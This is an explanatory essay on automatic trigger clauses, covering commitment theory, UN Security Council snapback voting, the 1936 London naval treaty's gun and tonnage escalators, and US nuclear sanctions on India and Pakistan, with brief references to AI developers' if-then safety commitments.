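# Automatic trigger clauses in sanctions, arms control and AI commitments

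## What a trigger clause is and why anyone would agree to one

A trigger clause is a rule, agreed in advance, that ties a response to a defined event. Governments write such clauses into treaties, sanctions laws and United Nations Security Council resolutions. Since 2023, some frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published similar pledges, called if-then commitments. Under these pledges, if a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place or stop work.

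Some clauses impose a penalty, and others only promise a decision. After a North Korean missile launch in November 2017, the Security Council tightened its sanctions, and UN News, in *Security Council further tightens sanctions against DPR Korea*, reported that the Council was determined to take further "significant measures" if there was another nuclear test or launch. The Council would have to vote again before any new measure could take effect, and the vote could fail. Under the Council's 2015 resolution on Iran, by contrast, the old sanctions could return without a new vote to impose them. According to Galbraith's *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (2015), if a state in the Iran nuclear deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return thirty days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Diplomats call this arrangement the snapback. The sanctions were already written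 down, and the date of their return would be known as soon as a state reported a breach. A response that takes effect without a further decision once somebody has made the finding is called a self-executing response.

### The parts of a clause

In a hypothetical treaty, ten countries agree that if Country A explodes a nuclear device, they will all stop selling it arms thirty days later.

The trigger event here is an explosion, which either happens or does not. Drafters often have to settle for something vaguer, such as "significant non-performance" of an agreement, and then people can argue about whether it has happened. Numerical thresholds raise a different problem. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that a bargainer can insist on a wage of $2.00 far more convincingly than on one of $2.07½, where anyone can ask why a few cents less would not do.

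Next, somebody has to notice the event. Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test, while detecting a breach inside a closed laboratory may require inspectors or an informer. Somebody must then make a finding, the formal decision that the trigger event has happened. Even if every government knows that Country A tested a bomb, the clause isn't triggered until the one official with the power to certify the test does so. Galbraith, a law professor, splits this part of the clause into the activator, who may set off the trigger, and the standard that the activator has to apply. In 1995 the Security Council made the UN Secretary-General the activator for ending a set of sanctions from the Yugoslav wars. The standard required him to report that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had all signed the Dayton peace accords. A clause could also give the activator complete discretion, or assign the role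 to a single state, a group of states or an international organisation.

The response in the example is the end of arms sales. The default is what happens if nobody acts or if the deciding body cannot agree, and drafters can reverse it with a few words. As the treaty is written, sales stop by default. If the ten countries had written that they "shall meet to consider" stopping sales and must decide unanimously, sales would continue by default, and one exporter could block a decision to stop them for years.

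The next part is the delay between finding and response, which Galbraith treats as a separate component and which can range from zero to years. A thirty-day delay gives Country A time to make amends and its friends time to lobby. Enforcement comes next. Ten governments have to tell their customs officers to turn back the crates, and somebody has to check that they do. The last part is a way out, which may be a waiver (legal authority to set aside a response the rule would otherwise require), an expiry date, or a vote to end the penalty once Country A gives up its bombs.

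### Why a body ties its own hands

A trigger clause takes away a body's freedom to look at the facts before it chooses, but keeping that freedom can make its threats less believable. Once Country A has tested a bomb, cutting off arms sales would cost the ten suppliers money and achieve little, because the test can't be undone. Country A's generals know this, so they rightly discount the threat.

Schelling described a kind of threat that the threatener "has no incentive to carry out" either before the event or after. By contrast, a shop that promises to match a rival's price cut is only announcing what it would do anyway. A threat of Schelling's kind helps the threatener only if the other side believes it, because then nobody has to carry it out. The threatener must therefore change its own incentives beforehand, in plain view, so that carrying out the threat becomes the better choice when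 the time comes.

Schelling gives the example of a house worth $20,000 to a buyer. The seller knows this and holds out. The buyer then makes an enforceable public bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At a price of $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he will refuse, and the seller knows it. The buyer wins the negotiation by making one of his own possible outcomes worse. Schelling concluded that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became chapter 2 of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

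Two of his qualifications apply directly to laws and treaties. First, the other side has to know about the commitment and understand it, or the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. Second, the seller can offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he declines. The buyer has therefore only moved the bargaining to somebody who may be harder to reach or less inclined to give way. A trigger clause in a statute has the same weakness wherever an official can waive it or a legislature can amend the law, and the target's lobbyists will know whom to approach.

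Being bound in advance can also protect the person who would otherwise have to decide from pleas for an exception. Schelling mentions police officers who write the car's number on a pre-numbered, unerasable ticket before they speak to the driver, and a rule at Yale that forbade instructors to change a grade once it was on record. Fewer people plead with an officer or instructor who can't change the outcome. A government under a mandatory sanctions law can likewise tell its exporters that it can't make an exception for them.

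*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that the difficulty extends well beyond threats. Its best-known example is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, but once houses stand on the plain, it makes sense to protect them with dams and levees, even though these are costly. Builders expect this, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees. If the government could bind itself never to do so, nobody would build there and it would spend nothing. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that is best when a government announces it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

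In a two-period model, a government sets one policy today and another tomorrow, and people choose today's behaviour with an eye to tomorrow's policy. When tomorrow arrives, a government that does its best from there on treats today's behaviour as fixed, so its calculation omits the term ∂x₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁), where π₂ is tomorrow's policy, x₁ and x₂ are people's behaviour today and tomorrow, and S is social welfare. This term is the effect of tomorrow's policy on what people do today, multiplied by the effect of what they do today on welfare. Deciding afresh each time gives the best result only if that product is zero, either because people did not look ahead or because what they did in advance did not affect welfare. Neither condition holds for a trigger clause, since its purpose is to change what the target does before the event.

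Promised rewards have the same problem. Once an inventor has produced a new drug, the efficient policy is to deny the patent and let everyone make it, and an inventor who expects that will not develop the drug. Sanctions that are supposed to end when the target complies raise the same doubt, because the states imposing them may be tempted to find reasons to keep them. The Security Council removed this temptation when it let the Secretary-General's report on Dayton end sanctions it had imposed earlier in the Yugoslav wars.

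Kydland and Prescott said their argument for rules did not depend on policymakers being "stupid or evil". Even a wise and well-meaning official who picks the best action each day will end up building levees for people who settled on a flood plain because they expected protection. Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules, so that everybody can see when an official departs from one, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggested that new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only two years after Congress passes them.

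In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can convince an opponent, tying hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they fail to follow through, typically because voters at home will punish a broken threat. They sink costs when they spend money now, for instance by mobilising troops, whether or not anyone challenges them. A trigger clause is a way of tying hands, because a government gives up little by signing it but, if it is well drafted, loses a good deal by breaking it. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands carries a higher risk of war. No one in the model bluffs, though real leaders sometimes do, and Fearon listed this as a puzzle his theory left open.

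A commitment binds more tightly when the penalty for breaking it is large relative to the gain. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and they find that ordinary tied-hands commitments would be weak. The gains from breaking such a promise might far exceed any loss of reputation, and American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited. They add that the people who make a promise may not be in office when it has to be kept. This last concern applies to nearly every trigger clause, and it is a fair reason to prefer a self-executing response to one that leaves the decision to later leaders.

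### What binding costs

Suppose the generals who ordered Country A's test fall from power three weeks later. The new government is fighting off a coup and offers to hand over the remaining bombs. On day thirty the ten suppliers still stop sending it arms, though every one of them may think this foolish. They did not foresee this situation when they wrote the rule.

This drawback always comes with the device, and the theorists who recommend commitment all acknowledge some form of it. Schelling warned that a bargainer can commit to a position beyond anything the other side can concede. He also warned that two parties may each commit before learning of the other's commitment, and then both carry out the harmful acts they committed to. In Fearon's model, the drawback is an added risk of war.

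A way out of the commitment reduces the danger of an unwise response, but it also gives the target reason to doubt that any response will come. Kydland and Prescott's exception for emergencies has the same problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as an emergency, and that person will be under pressure just when they have to decide. Schelling also noted that a party who wants to back down will look for an "excuse", usually a reinterpretation of the original commitment that makes retreat look like compliance. Vague trigger events provide many such excuses.

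### How the Security Council votes

Several of the best-documented trigger clauses come from the UN Security Council, whose voting rules determine how reliable its promises are. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that serve two-year terms. Its strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. Decisions under Chapter VII bind every UN member, and Article 41 of that chapter covers measures short of armed force, in practice mostly sanctions. The Security Council's *S/RES/2397 (2017)*, the December 2017 resolution on North Korea, invokes both Chapter VII and Article 41.

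Security Council voting follows Article 27 of the Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Voting System*. A procedural decision needs nine votes from any members. Any other decision needs nine votes including "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each of the five a veto. Abstaining does not count as a veto, as Galbraith points out, so a permanent member can let a resolution it dislikes pass without voting for it.

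One permanent member can use its veto to block new sanctions or to keep existing ones that have no end date. Galbraith argues that the risk of being stuck with measures they no longer favour makes members wary of passing resolutions. A clause that lets somebody end the measures without a new vote reduces that fear. Governments therefore have a second reason to agree to a trigger, apart from deterrence, because a government that doubts a deal will accept it more readily if it has the power to end it.

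Drafters can also use a reversed vote, a rule under which the response happens unless enough members vote to stop it. *Will the Iran Plan of Action "snapback" provision have a wider impact* (Sievers and Daws, 2015) explains how this changes the effect of a veto in the Council. Normally, any of the five permanent members can veto a proposal to impose sanctions. If sanctions instead return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted, one permanent member's veto is enough to bring them back. Some of the Council's sanctions committees had already used a milder version, in which a decision was adopted automatically unless the members agreed by consensus to reject it. No permanent member can be forced to accept a reversed vote, because any of the five could veto the resolution that sets it up.

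### When a threat deters

How much difference the reversal makes is a matter of arithmetic. Country A weighs what it gains from the forbidden act against what it expects to lose. Let p be the probability that the response follows, C the cost of the response to Country A, and G its gain from the act. It refrains if

p × C > G.

The p that matters is Country A's own estimate. Classical deterrence theory, as Fearon (2002) describes it, predicts that threats work better when the would-be aggressor thinks they are more likely to be carried out. He faults the theory for ignoring the manoeuvres that come before the decision to attack. A drafter cannot make a doubtful threat effective just by increasing the penalty, because raising C can lower p. Schelling saw no harm in a very large threat as long as people believe it, but its size may make them stop believing it.

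Suppose five veto holders decide on sanctions, and each independently favours them after a real violation with probability 0.8. If all five must agree, the probability of sanctions is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If one government's support is enough, the same five governments with the same opinions impose sanctions 99.97% of the time, because sanctions fail only when all five oppose them, which has probability 0.2⁵.

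Suppose sanctions would cost Country A 50 units and the violation would gain it 30. Country A refrains if p, the probability of sanctions, is above 30/50, or 60%. If sanctions require unanimity, their expected cost is about 16, so Country A commits the violation. If one member can impose them, the expected cost is almost 50, so it refrains. For p to reach 60%, each of the five members would have to favour sanctions with a probability of about 90% under unanimity, or 17% if one member is enough.

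Letting a single member trigger sanctions also makes it more likely that Country A is sanctioned when it has done nothing wrong. Suppose each of five members, through bad intelligence or ill will, independently has a 0.1 probability of wrongly wanting sanctions. The chance of a wrongful response is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, if all five must agree, and 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, if one is enough.

A figure that high is unfair to Country A, and it also weakens deterrence. The condition p × C > G assumes that a country that complies will not be sanctioned. If Country A will be sanctioned 41% of the time even when it complies, a violation raises the probability of sanctions by only 59 percentage points. The expected added loss is 59% of 50, or 29.5, which is just below the gain of 30, so on these numbers the most sensitive trigger no longer deters a violation. The table extends the calculation to the rules in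 between.

| Members who must want sanctions | Chance of sanctions after a violation | Chance of sanctions without one | Expected cost that the violation adds (gain: 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 0.001% | 16.4 |
| Any four | 74% | 0.05% | 36.8 |
| Any three | 94% | 0.9% | 46.7 |
| Any two | 99.3% | 8% | 45.6 |
| Any one | 99.97% | 41% | 29.5 |

The options in the middle rows do best. Galbraith reached a similar view by legal reasoning. She thought that letting a single state activate the trigger was worth the drawbacks in the Iran deal, but she advised the Council to set a higher threshold in most other cases. One option she named was activation by two permanent members acting together.

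The assumption that members vote independently is illustrative but unrealistic, because permanent members consult one another, share intelligence and vote with their allies. If all five always voted the same way, every row of the table would show 80% and 10%, and the choice of rule would make no difference. If they formed two blocs that voted independently of each other, requiring unanimity would produce sanctions after 64% of real violations, just enough to deter. Letting either bloc impose sanctions alone would produce them 19% of the time when there was no violation.

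Giving all five members the same probability is just as artificial. One of the five may be a patron of Country A that will never vote to punish it. If sanctions require unanimity, p is then zero, whatever the other four want and however large the stated penalty. If one member's vote is enough, the other four still bring sanctions with a probability of 99.8%.

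## The naval gun limit in the London treaty of 1936

In the 1920s and 1930s the leading naval powers tried to avoid an arms race in battleships by limiting the number each could own, the size of the ships and the size of their guns. Under the Washington treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan agreed that no new battleship would displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns with a calibre (the inner width of the barrel) of more than 16 inches. That treaty and most of a follow-up signed in London in 1930 were due to expire at the end of 1936, so the five powers met in London in December 1935 to negotiate a replacement.

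Japan walked out of the conference within weeks. The old treaties gave it a ratio of three to America's five and Britain's five, and it wanted equality. Davis (1936), who had led the American delegation, told the US Senate in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* that the others could not accept this, because the powers' needs differed so much that equal fleets would make Japan superior. Britain, France and the United States signed the Second London Naval Treaty on 25 March 1936, but Italy did not. The treaty capped the size and guns of each type of ship, but not the number of ships, and required the parties to tell one another in advance what they would build.

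Britain wanted to lower the limit on battleship guns to 14 inches, largely to save money, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. A shell's weight grows roughly with the cube of its width, so a 16-inch shell is about half as heavy again as a 14-inch one. American planners distrusted Japan and disliked the idea, so the drafters added a condition. Article 4, as reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, sets the limit at 14 inches. But if any party to the Washington treaty "should fail to enter into an agreement to conform to this provision" by 1 April 1937 at the latest, the maximum "shall be 16 in."

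### Japan's refusal

The trigger event was a failure to make a promise by a certain date. Japan did not have to build a large gun or announce that it meant to, and the limit would have risen even if its government had never replied.

This wording meant that the other powers did not need intelligence on Japan's guns. In December 1936 the American ambassador in Tokyo, Grew (1936), reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that naval attachés there generally thought Japan might build battleships as large as 50,000 tons. His British colleague had told him in confidence that the Japanese navy was testing 18-inch guns. The navy minister had just said that the navy would keep its construction secret. If Article 4 had required proof of an oversized gun, the attachés' opinions would not have been enough. Japan's foreign ministry, however, could easily say whether Japan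 had agreed to the limit.

In January 1937 the US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, passed on a British list of governments that had agreed to 14 inches. The list included Italy, which had not signed the treaty. Lawyers could have debated whether Italy's assent counted as an agreement, but one missing agreement was enough to trigger the clause, so Japan's refusal made the question irrelevant.

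Britain formally pressed Japan for an answer on 18 January. *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)* (Hull, 1937) records that the Japanese promised a definitive reply in "a week or a little more", but they took nearly ten weeks. The Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, told the House of Commons on 7 April that Japan had declined on 27 March (Hansard, 1937). The delay gained Japan nothing because the deadline did not move, though stalling often helps a government that would rather avoid a decision. The limit rose five days after the refusal, a year and a week after the treaty was signed. No conference met, and no official had to certify anything. When a member of Parliament suggested that the treaty's value was now "practically nil", Eden disagreed and said that the government did not intend at present to seek a revision.

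The treaty as a whole did not come into force until that summer, so the 14-inch limit was never legally binding, but it influenced the design of five British battleships.

### British and American designs

Britain had to order new battleships before it knew what Japan would do. In July 1936, eight months before the deadline, the First Lord of the Admiralty announced that he had ordered two. He wanted builders to lay the keels in January 1937, the earliest date the Washington treaty allowed, according to a document in the online archive ibiblio. As Navy General Board explains, the Admiralty gave the two ships, *King George V* and *Prince of Wales*, 14-inch guns because it knew the new limit was coming. By April 1937, switching to a larger gun would have required new turrets and caused a long delay while Germany was rearming. Britain completed five ships of the class, each with ten 14-inch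 guns.

The Americans were running later, partly because of their own trigger clause. Congress had voted the first money for two new battleships on condition that the President "determines as a fact" that another signatory of the 1930 treaty had begun replacing its old battleships. Britain's building programme met that condition, and the American ships were still at an early stage when the gun deadline passed. Their designers had also planned for twelve 14-inch guns in four-gun turrets that the navy could exchange for turrets with three 16-inch guns.

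President Roosevelt delayed adopting the larger gun. On 4 June 1937 the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, a telegram also sent to the American ambassadors in Paris, Rome and Tokyo, stated that he "would deplore the necessity" of going to 16 inches but had to decide soon. It asked whether the other four powers would keep to 14 inches anyway, and requested answers before 21 June. In a second telegram to London an hour later, Hull (1937) explained that the question was really for Japan. Britain, France and Italy reportedly replied favourably. Japan refused again, and the Otago Daily Times' *GUN CALIBRES* (1937) carried a correspondent's view that nothing since March had made the Japanese navy more willing to forgo "the advantages of liberty and secrecy". The two ships, *North Carolina* and *Washington*, each got nine 16-inch guns,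 though their armour was still designed to stop 14-inch shells.

The clause therefore protected the United States from being outgunned under a limit that Japan had rejected, but it did much less for Britain, which had already chosen its guns.

### The escalator clause

The treaty's limit on tonnage had no such deadline. To exceed 35,000 tons, the parties had to use Article 25, the escalator clause, which applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits. A party that wanted to respond had to tell the others what it planned and why. All of them then had to consult and try to keep the departures small. Three months after the first notice, each party was free to depart from the limits unless they had agreed otherwise. As with the gun limit, failure to agree loosened the restriction, so a reluctant party could use the consultations to delay the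 others but could not stop them.

The trigger event was hard to establish. In February 1938 Eden told Parliament of "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building or planning oversized ships (Hansard, 1938). Britain, France and the United States had delivered notes in Tokyo on 5 February asking for information and assurances. Japan refused to give either and turned down a British proposal to consult on future limits (Hansard, 14 February 1938). But Article 25 did not list a refusal to answer among its trigger events.

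American officials disagreed about which article of the treaty to use. According to *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)*, the US Navy wanted to use Article 25, but Davis objected that the government could not certify that Japan had authorised or built such a ship. He preferred Article 26, which covered "any change of circumstances" affecting a party's security. Its conditions were easier to meet, but Moffat read it as freeing only the current year's building programme, whereas Article 25 would lift the limits on size and guns until the treaty expired at the end of 1942.

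On 8 March Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship outside the limits. The French could not confirm one either. About a week later Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, gave way and proposed a statement that Japan's refusal to give information left the parties no alternative but to accept the reports. Under Article 4 nobody had needed to argue for such an inference from silence, because the lack of a promise was itself the triggering event. Under Article 25 the three governments needed more than six weeks after Japan's refusal to reach that inference.

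The reports were true. In November 1937, Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato* in a screened-off dockyard. The ship was designed to displace more than 60,000 tons and carry 18-inch guns. The event that Article 25 required had taken place months before, but the parties still could not prove it.

Britain and the United States published their notices on 1 April 1938. The China Mail's *BIGGER BATTLESHIPS* (1938) pointed out that the British notice mentioned only tonnage, while the Americans also reserved the right to fit guns larger than 16 inches. The consultations that followed were mostly about a new ceiling. Hull had wanted no ceiling. France feared that without one the continental navies would start building bigger ships, and Britain hoped for a lower one than it got.

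On 30 June the three governments signed a protocol that raised the tonnage limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. The First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, told the Commons that 45,000 tons was the lowest figure they could agree on, according to Hansard (1938). He added that Britain did not intend to build anything above 40,000 tons for the present. Britain signed a similar protocol with Germany the same day, under a separate naval treaty.

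The protocol came ninety days after the notices, exactly the three-month waiting period in Article 25, since the treaty defines a month as thirty days. The whole process had taken almost five months from the notes of 5 February. If the Americans had also needed the escalator clause for their 16-inch guns, they would have had to wait for them until more than a year after work began on *North Carolina* and *Washington*.

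### Release from restraint

Both clauses provided for a release from restraint, in which the trigger event frees the parties from a limit they had accepted. A penalty, by contrast, can hurt those who impose it. The ten suppliers who cut off Country A's arms lose sales, and may find a reason not to follow through. The US Navy already wanted freedom to build bigger ships, so no one had to persuade it to make a sacrifice. In Schelling's terms, the response was closer to a shop matching a rival's price cut than to a threat its maker would rather not carry out. The same is true when an AI company reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival does, as OpenAI has in its safety framework.

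A release still harms the governments that preferred the limit. Britain had wanted cheaper ships. France told its partners that battleships above 35,000 tons would have "grave consequences" for it, as Johnson, the American chargé in London, reported on 1 March 1938. Neither could keep the limits in place alone. At least six governments, including Germany and, with an exception for two ships, the Soviet Union, had been content with 14-inch guns, but one refusal ended that limit for all the treaty's parties. Article 4 also had no provision for restoring the 14-inch limit if Japan changed its mind, so Roosevelt had to ask for a new agreement in June 1937.

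There is little sign that the gun clause put pressure on Japan. The condition for deterrence, p × C > G, helps to explain why. The probability of the response, p, was close to 1, but the harm to Japan, C, was small, because rivals would only return to the gun size they had been allowed since 1922. The gain, G, was large. Attachés in Tokyo told Grew that a much bigger type of battleship might make existing ones obsolete and so let Japan achieve through quality the parity it lacked in numbers. Japan's naval staff had asked for designs with 18-inch guns in 1934, well before anyone drafted Article 4. Japan also said it opposed a limit on guns without a limit on numbers, and the clause did not address that objection.

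British diplomats also tried to pressure Japan into accepting the limit in January 1937, but it refused. Their instructions were to say that Japan would be the only power opposing the limit, and that a refusal would be hard to reconcile with its recent professions of friendship.

The threat of bigger ships may have caused more concern. In early 1938 the Japanese ambassador in London, on his own initiative, asked the Foreign Office what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. British officials tentatively replied that Japan would have to declare that it was not building, and had no present intention of building, anything outside the limits. It would also have to supply maximum figures for tonnage and guns and give warning of any change. Japan could not truthfully have made that declaration, because *Yamato* was already under construction. The British were not hopeful, and a month later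 they sent their notice.

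## United States sanctions laws and the nuclear programmes of India and Pakistan

Since the 1970s the United States Congress has written trigger clauses that cut off aid, loans and arms sales to countries that take certain steps towards nuclear weapons. These clauses impose penalties, whereas those in the London treaty freed their parties from a limit. The steps differ from law to law, so a country can trigger the penalties in one law but not those in another, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) explains.

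The Glenn and Pressler Amendments had opposite defaults. Under the Glenn Amendment, a country kept its American aid until the president found that it had exploded a nuclear device. Under the Pressler Amendment, Pakistan lost its aid unless the president certified every year that it did not have one. Presidents avoided cutting off Pakistan's aid until 1990, even though the Pressler Amendment seems harder to evade because the penalty applies if the president does nothing. India, by contrast, came under Glenn Amendment sanctions two days after its first test of 1998.

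### Pakistan's aid during the Afghan war

The Symington Amendment of 1976 bars most American aid to a country that trades in uranium enrichment technology outside international safeguards, according to Hathaway's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000). Enrichment can produce fuel for a reactor or, if taken further, the core of a bomb. A year later, Senator John Glenn added a provision penalising countries that received or exploded a nuclear device, or that traded in the technology for separating plutonium, the other bomb material. The president could waive the penalty in Glenn's provision.

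*Nuclear Sanctions* (Grimmett 2001), a legal study for the Congressional Research Service, dates the first cut-off of aid to Pakistan to April 1979, after American officials found what they considered incontrovertible evidence that Pakistan was secretly building an enrichment plant. Eight months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. American weapons for the Afghan resistance had to pass through Pakistan, and the Reagan administration could hardly ask the Pakistani government to carry them while withholding aid.

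By Glenn's account to the Senate in July 1998, the administration then asked Congress to repeal the Symington Amendment. Congress refused, but agreed to waive it for six years. At the same time it accepted Glenn's proposal to take away the president's power to waive the penalty for a nuclear explosion. Glenn thought that Pakistan would count on Reagan to put the Cold War first for as long as the war lasted, and he wanted one penalty that a president could not waive. The new limit was much looser than the old one, because Pakistan could now enrich uranium and keep its aid as long as it did not explode a nuclear device.

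In 1985 Congress again changed the threshold for cutting off aid, with the Pressler Amendment, which applied only to Pakistan. Each year, before Pakistan could receive aid, the president had to certify that it did not "possess a nuclear explosive device" and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its having one. The amendment contained no waiver. According to Hathaway, few people in 1985 expected the penalty ever to take effect, and its main purpose was to warn Pakistan not to push its programme too far.

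Presidents Reagan and Bush kept certifying until October 1989, although by Glenn's account Pakistan had made its bomb about three years before the aid stopped. The law's wording gave a president some room for interpretation. Rydell (1999) points out in *Giving Nonproliferation Norms Teeth* that Pakistani officials had long distinguished between having the parts of a bomb and having a bomb. (Rydell worked for Glenn and helped to draft the 1994 version of his amendment, so he is well informed but not neutral.) Presidents also had a reason to certify, since refusing would have put the supply route into Afghanistan at risk and signing risked little more than complaints from senators like Glenn.

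The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. Bush certified Pakistan again that October, while Afghans were still fighting one another, but did not do so in October 1990. If Glenn's dating is right, Pakistan had stopped qualifying for certification by about 1987, and the main change in 1990 was that the United States needed Pakistan less. By then Pakistan had received more than $5 billion in military and economic aid since the start of the 1980s. The cut-off hurt Pakistan, which had bought 28 F-16 fighter aircraft that the United States did not deliver.

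The Pressler Amendment cut off aid to Pakistan by default, but the president could keep it going by signing a certification, and he needed Pakistan's help to run a war. A strict default has little effect when an honest finding would work against the aims of the official who makes it.

### Section 102(b)

In 1994 Congress rewrote the Glenn Amendment and placed it in section 102(b) of the Arms Export Control Act. Glenn later said he had made the law tough because earlier administrations had been "sort of wishy-washy on sanctions". The Senate passed versions of the proposal four times by unanimous voice vote.

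The main trigger is a "non-nuclear-weapon state" receiving or exploding a nuclear device. Grimmett sets out the law's definitions of both terms. A country counts as non-nuclear unless it exploded a device before 1 January 1967, the cut-off date in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so no country can escape the law by becoming a nuclear power. A device is anything designed to release, in an instant, more energy from nuclear material than a pound of TNT would. The definition applies "whether assembled or disassembled", so Pakistan's distinction between a bomb and its parts made no difference under the law.

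The law also penalises a country that supplies a bomb, or certain components or designs, to a non-nuclear state. The first Bush administration wanted a waiver for components and designs, but the bill's supporters feared that any waiver would encourage cheating. Rydell describes the resulting compromise, which let the president waive the penalty for items that were important to a bomb, but not for items that the supplier knew the buyer needed to complete one.

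The sanctions apply "in the event that the President determines" that the triggering event has happened, and the clause sets no deadline for that determination. Once he has made it, he must report to Congress and impose the sanctions "forthwith".

The President may delay the sanctions only once for each explosion, for up to thirty days on which Congress is in session, if he certifies that imposing them at once would harm national security. The delay also makes a fast-track Senate procedure available for a joint resolution that would let him waive sanctions on the ground that they would seriously damage nonproliferation policy or endanger American security. Without such a resolution, he has no general waiver. The section also did not say how the sanctions would end. A country could not have them lifted by signing a treaty or dismantling its weapons, and Congress would apparently have to pass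 a new law.

The penalties in the final law went well beyond cutting aid. Glenn had warned in 1993 that the threat of aid cuts would lose force as aid budgets shrank. The United States had to stop foreign aid to the sanctioned country, except humanitarian and food aid, and end arms sales, arms export licences and military financing. Government agencies had to refuse credit and loan guarantees, and American representatives at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had to oppose lending to the country. American banks could not lend to its government except for purchases of food and other farm goods, and the president had to prohibit exports of certain sensitive technology.

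### Two days in May

On 11 May 1998 India announced that it had exploded three nuclear devices underground that day. American intelligence had missed the preparations, but this did not affect the finding that India had tested, because India's government had made the tests public. On 13 May India announced two more tests. The same day, President Clinton signed a determination about the first three and ordered sanctions under section 102(b), which no president had used before.

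Clinton then sent a team under Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, to persuade Pakistan not to test as well. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* (1998) notes that many people expected Talbott to offer a settlement over the undelivered F-16s. Pakistan had fifteen days to see how the law had affected India before it announced five tests on 28 May. It announced a sixth on 30 May, and Clinton imposed the same sanctions on Pakistan that day. He did not use the permitted delay in either case, so he gave up the fast track to a waiver.

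The law required sanctions but left officials much to decide about what they meant, since no president had used it before and no agency had written rules for it. The administration did not announce its full plan until 18 June. The ban on bank lending was especially difficult because the Indian state was so deeply involved in the country's banks, and officials planned a separate executive order for it. The Commerce Department finalised its export rules only on 19 November, six months after the tests. When Pakistan sought an IMF loan in July, the administration decided that abstaining from the vote would count as opposing the loan, according to Grimmett.

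The finding took two days because India had supplied the evidence itself. A president can take much longer when the offender denies everything, as a case under a related law shows. The Chemical and Biological Weapons Control and Warfare Elimination Act of 1991, a model for Glenn's 1994 law, requires sanctions on a government that the president finds has used chemical weapons. In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia within days, and the United States expelled sixty Russian officials over the attack before the end of the month. But the United States did not make the formal finding that triggered the sanctions until August, five months after the poisoning.

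The 1991 law also calls for a second, harsher round of sanctions three months after the finding, unless the president certifies that the government has stopped using such weapons, has given assurances and will allow inspections. Russia did not satisfy the United States on any of these conditions, so the second round was due in November 2018, but the administration imposed it about nine months late, in August 2019. Even with a finding in place and a date set by statute, the executive delayed the sanctions until it was ready.

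### How Congress undid the sanctions

Congress had made the sanctions on India and Pakistan hard for a president to lift. It began lifting them itself within nine weeks.

Pakistan was the leading foreign buyer of American white wheat and was due to hold a wheat auction in mid-July. American farmers could not compete without government export credit, which section 102(b) prohibited. The law exempted food aid and bank loans for buying food, but not the Department of Agriculture's export credits. The Senate skipped its usual committee review and voted 98–0 to exempt the credits for a year. Clinton signed the bill on 14 July, the day before the auction closed, and American farmers won the contract. Hathaway found that in the debates, House members talked mostly about lost markets and hardly mentioned nuclear weapons.

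An earlier version of the wheat bill would have let the president waive other sanctions too, but its sponsors removed that provision after Glenn threatened to filibuster. The day after the House passed the wheat bill, the Senate took up an amendment by Senator Sam Brownback of Kansas that did much the same thing as the removed provision. Glenn was away, training for a flight on the space shuttle, and one insider told Hathaway that the timing was more than a happy coincidence.

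Brownback's measure became law on 21 October 1998. It let the president waive most of the economic sanctions for one year, but not the bans on arms sales, military financing and sensitive exports. Within weeks, Clinton used the waiver to restore trade finance, bank lending and military training for both countries, and to support IMF help for Pakistan. In December he also agreed to pay Pakistan about $325 million in cash, plus $140 million in goods, for the undelivered F-16s.

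A second Brownback measure, signed on 25 October 1999, gave the president permanent authority to waive every sanction in section 102(b) and the older Symington and Pressler penalties on Pakistan. Seventeen months after its tests, Pakistan was in a better position under American nonproliferation law than at any time since 1990. Congress had approved the measure within two days of a military coup in Islamabad. The coup set off a separate trigger clause, which cuts aid to a country whose army deposes its elected leader, and this clause kept much of Pakistan's aid blocked.

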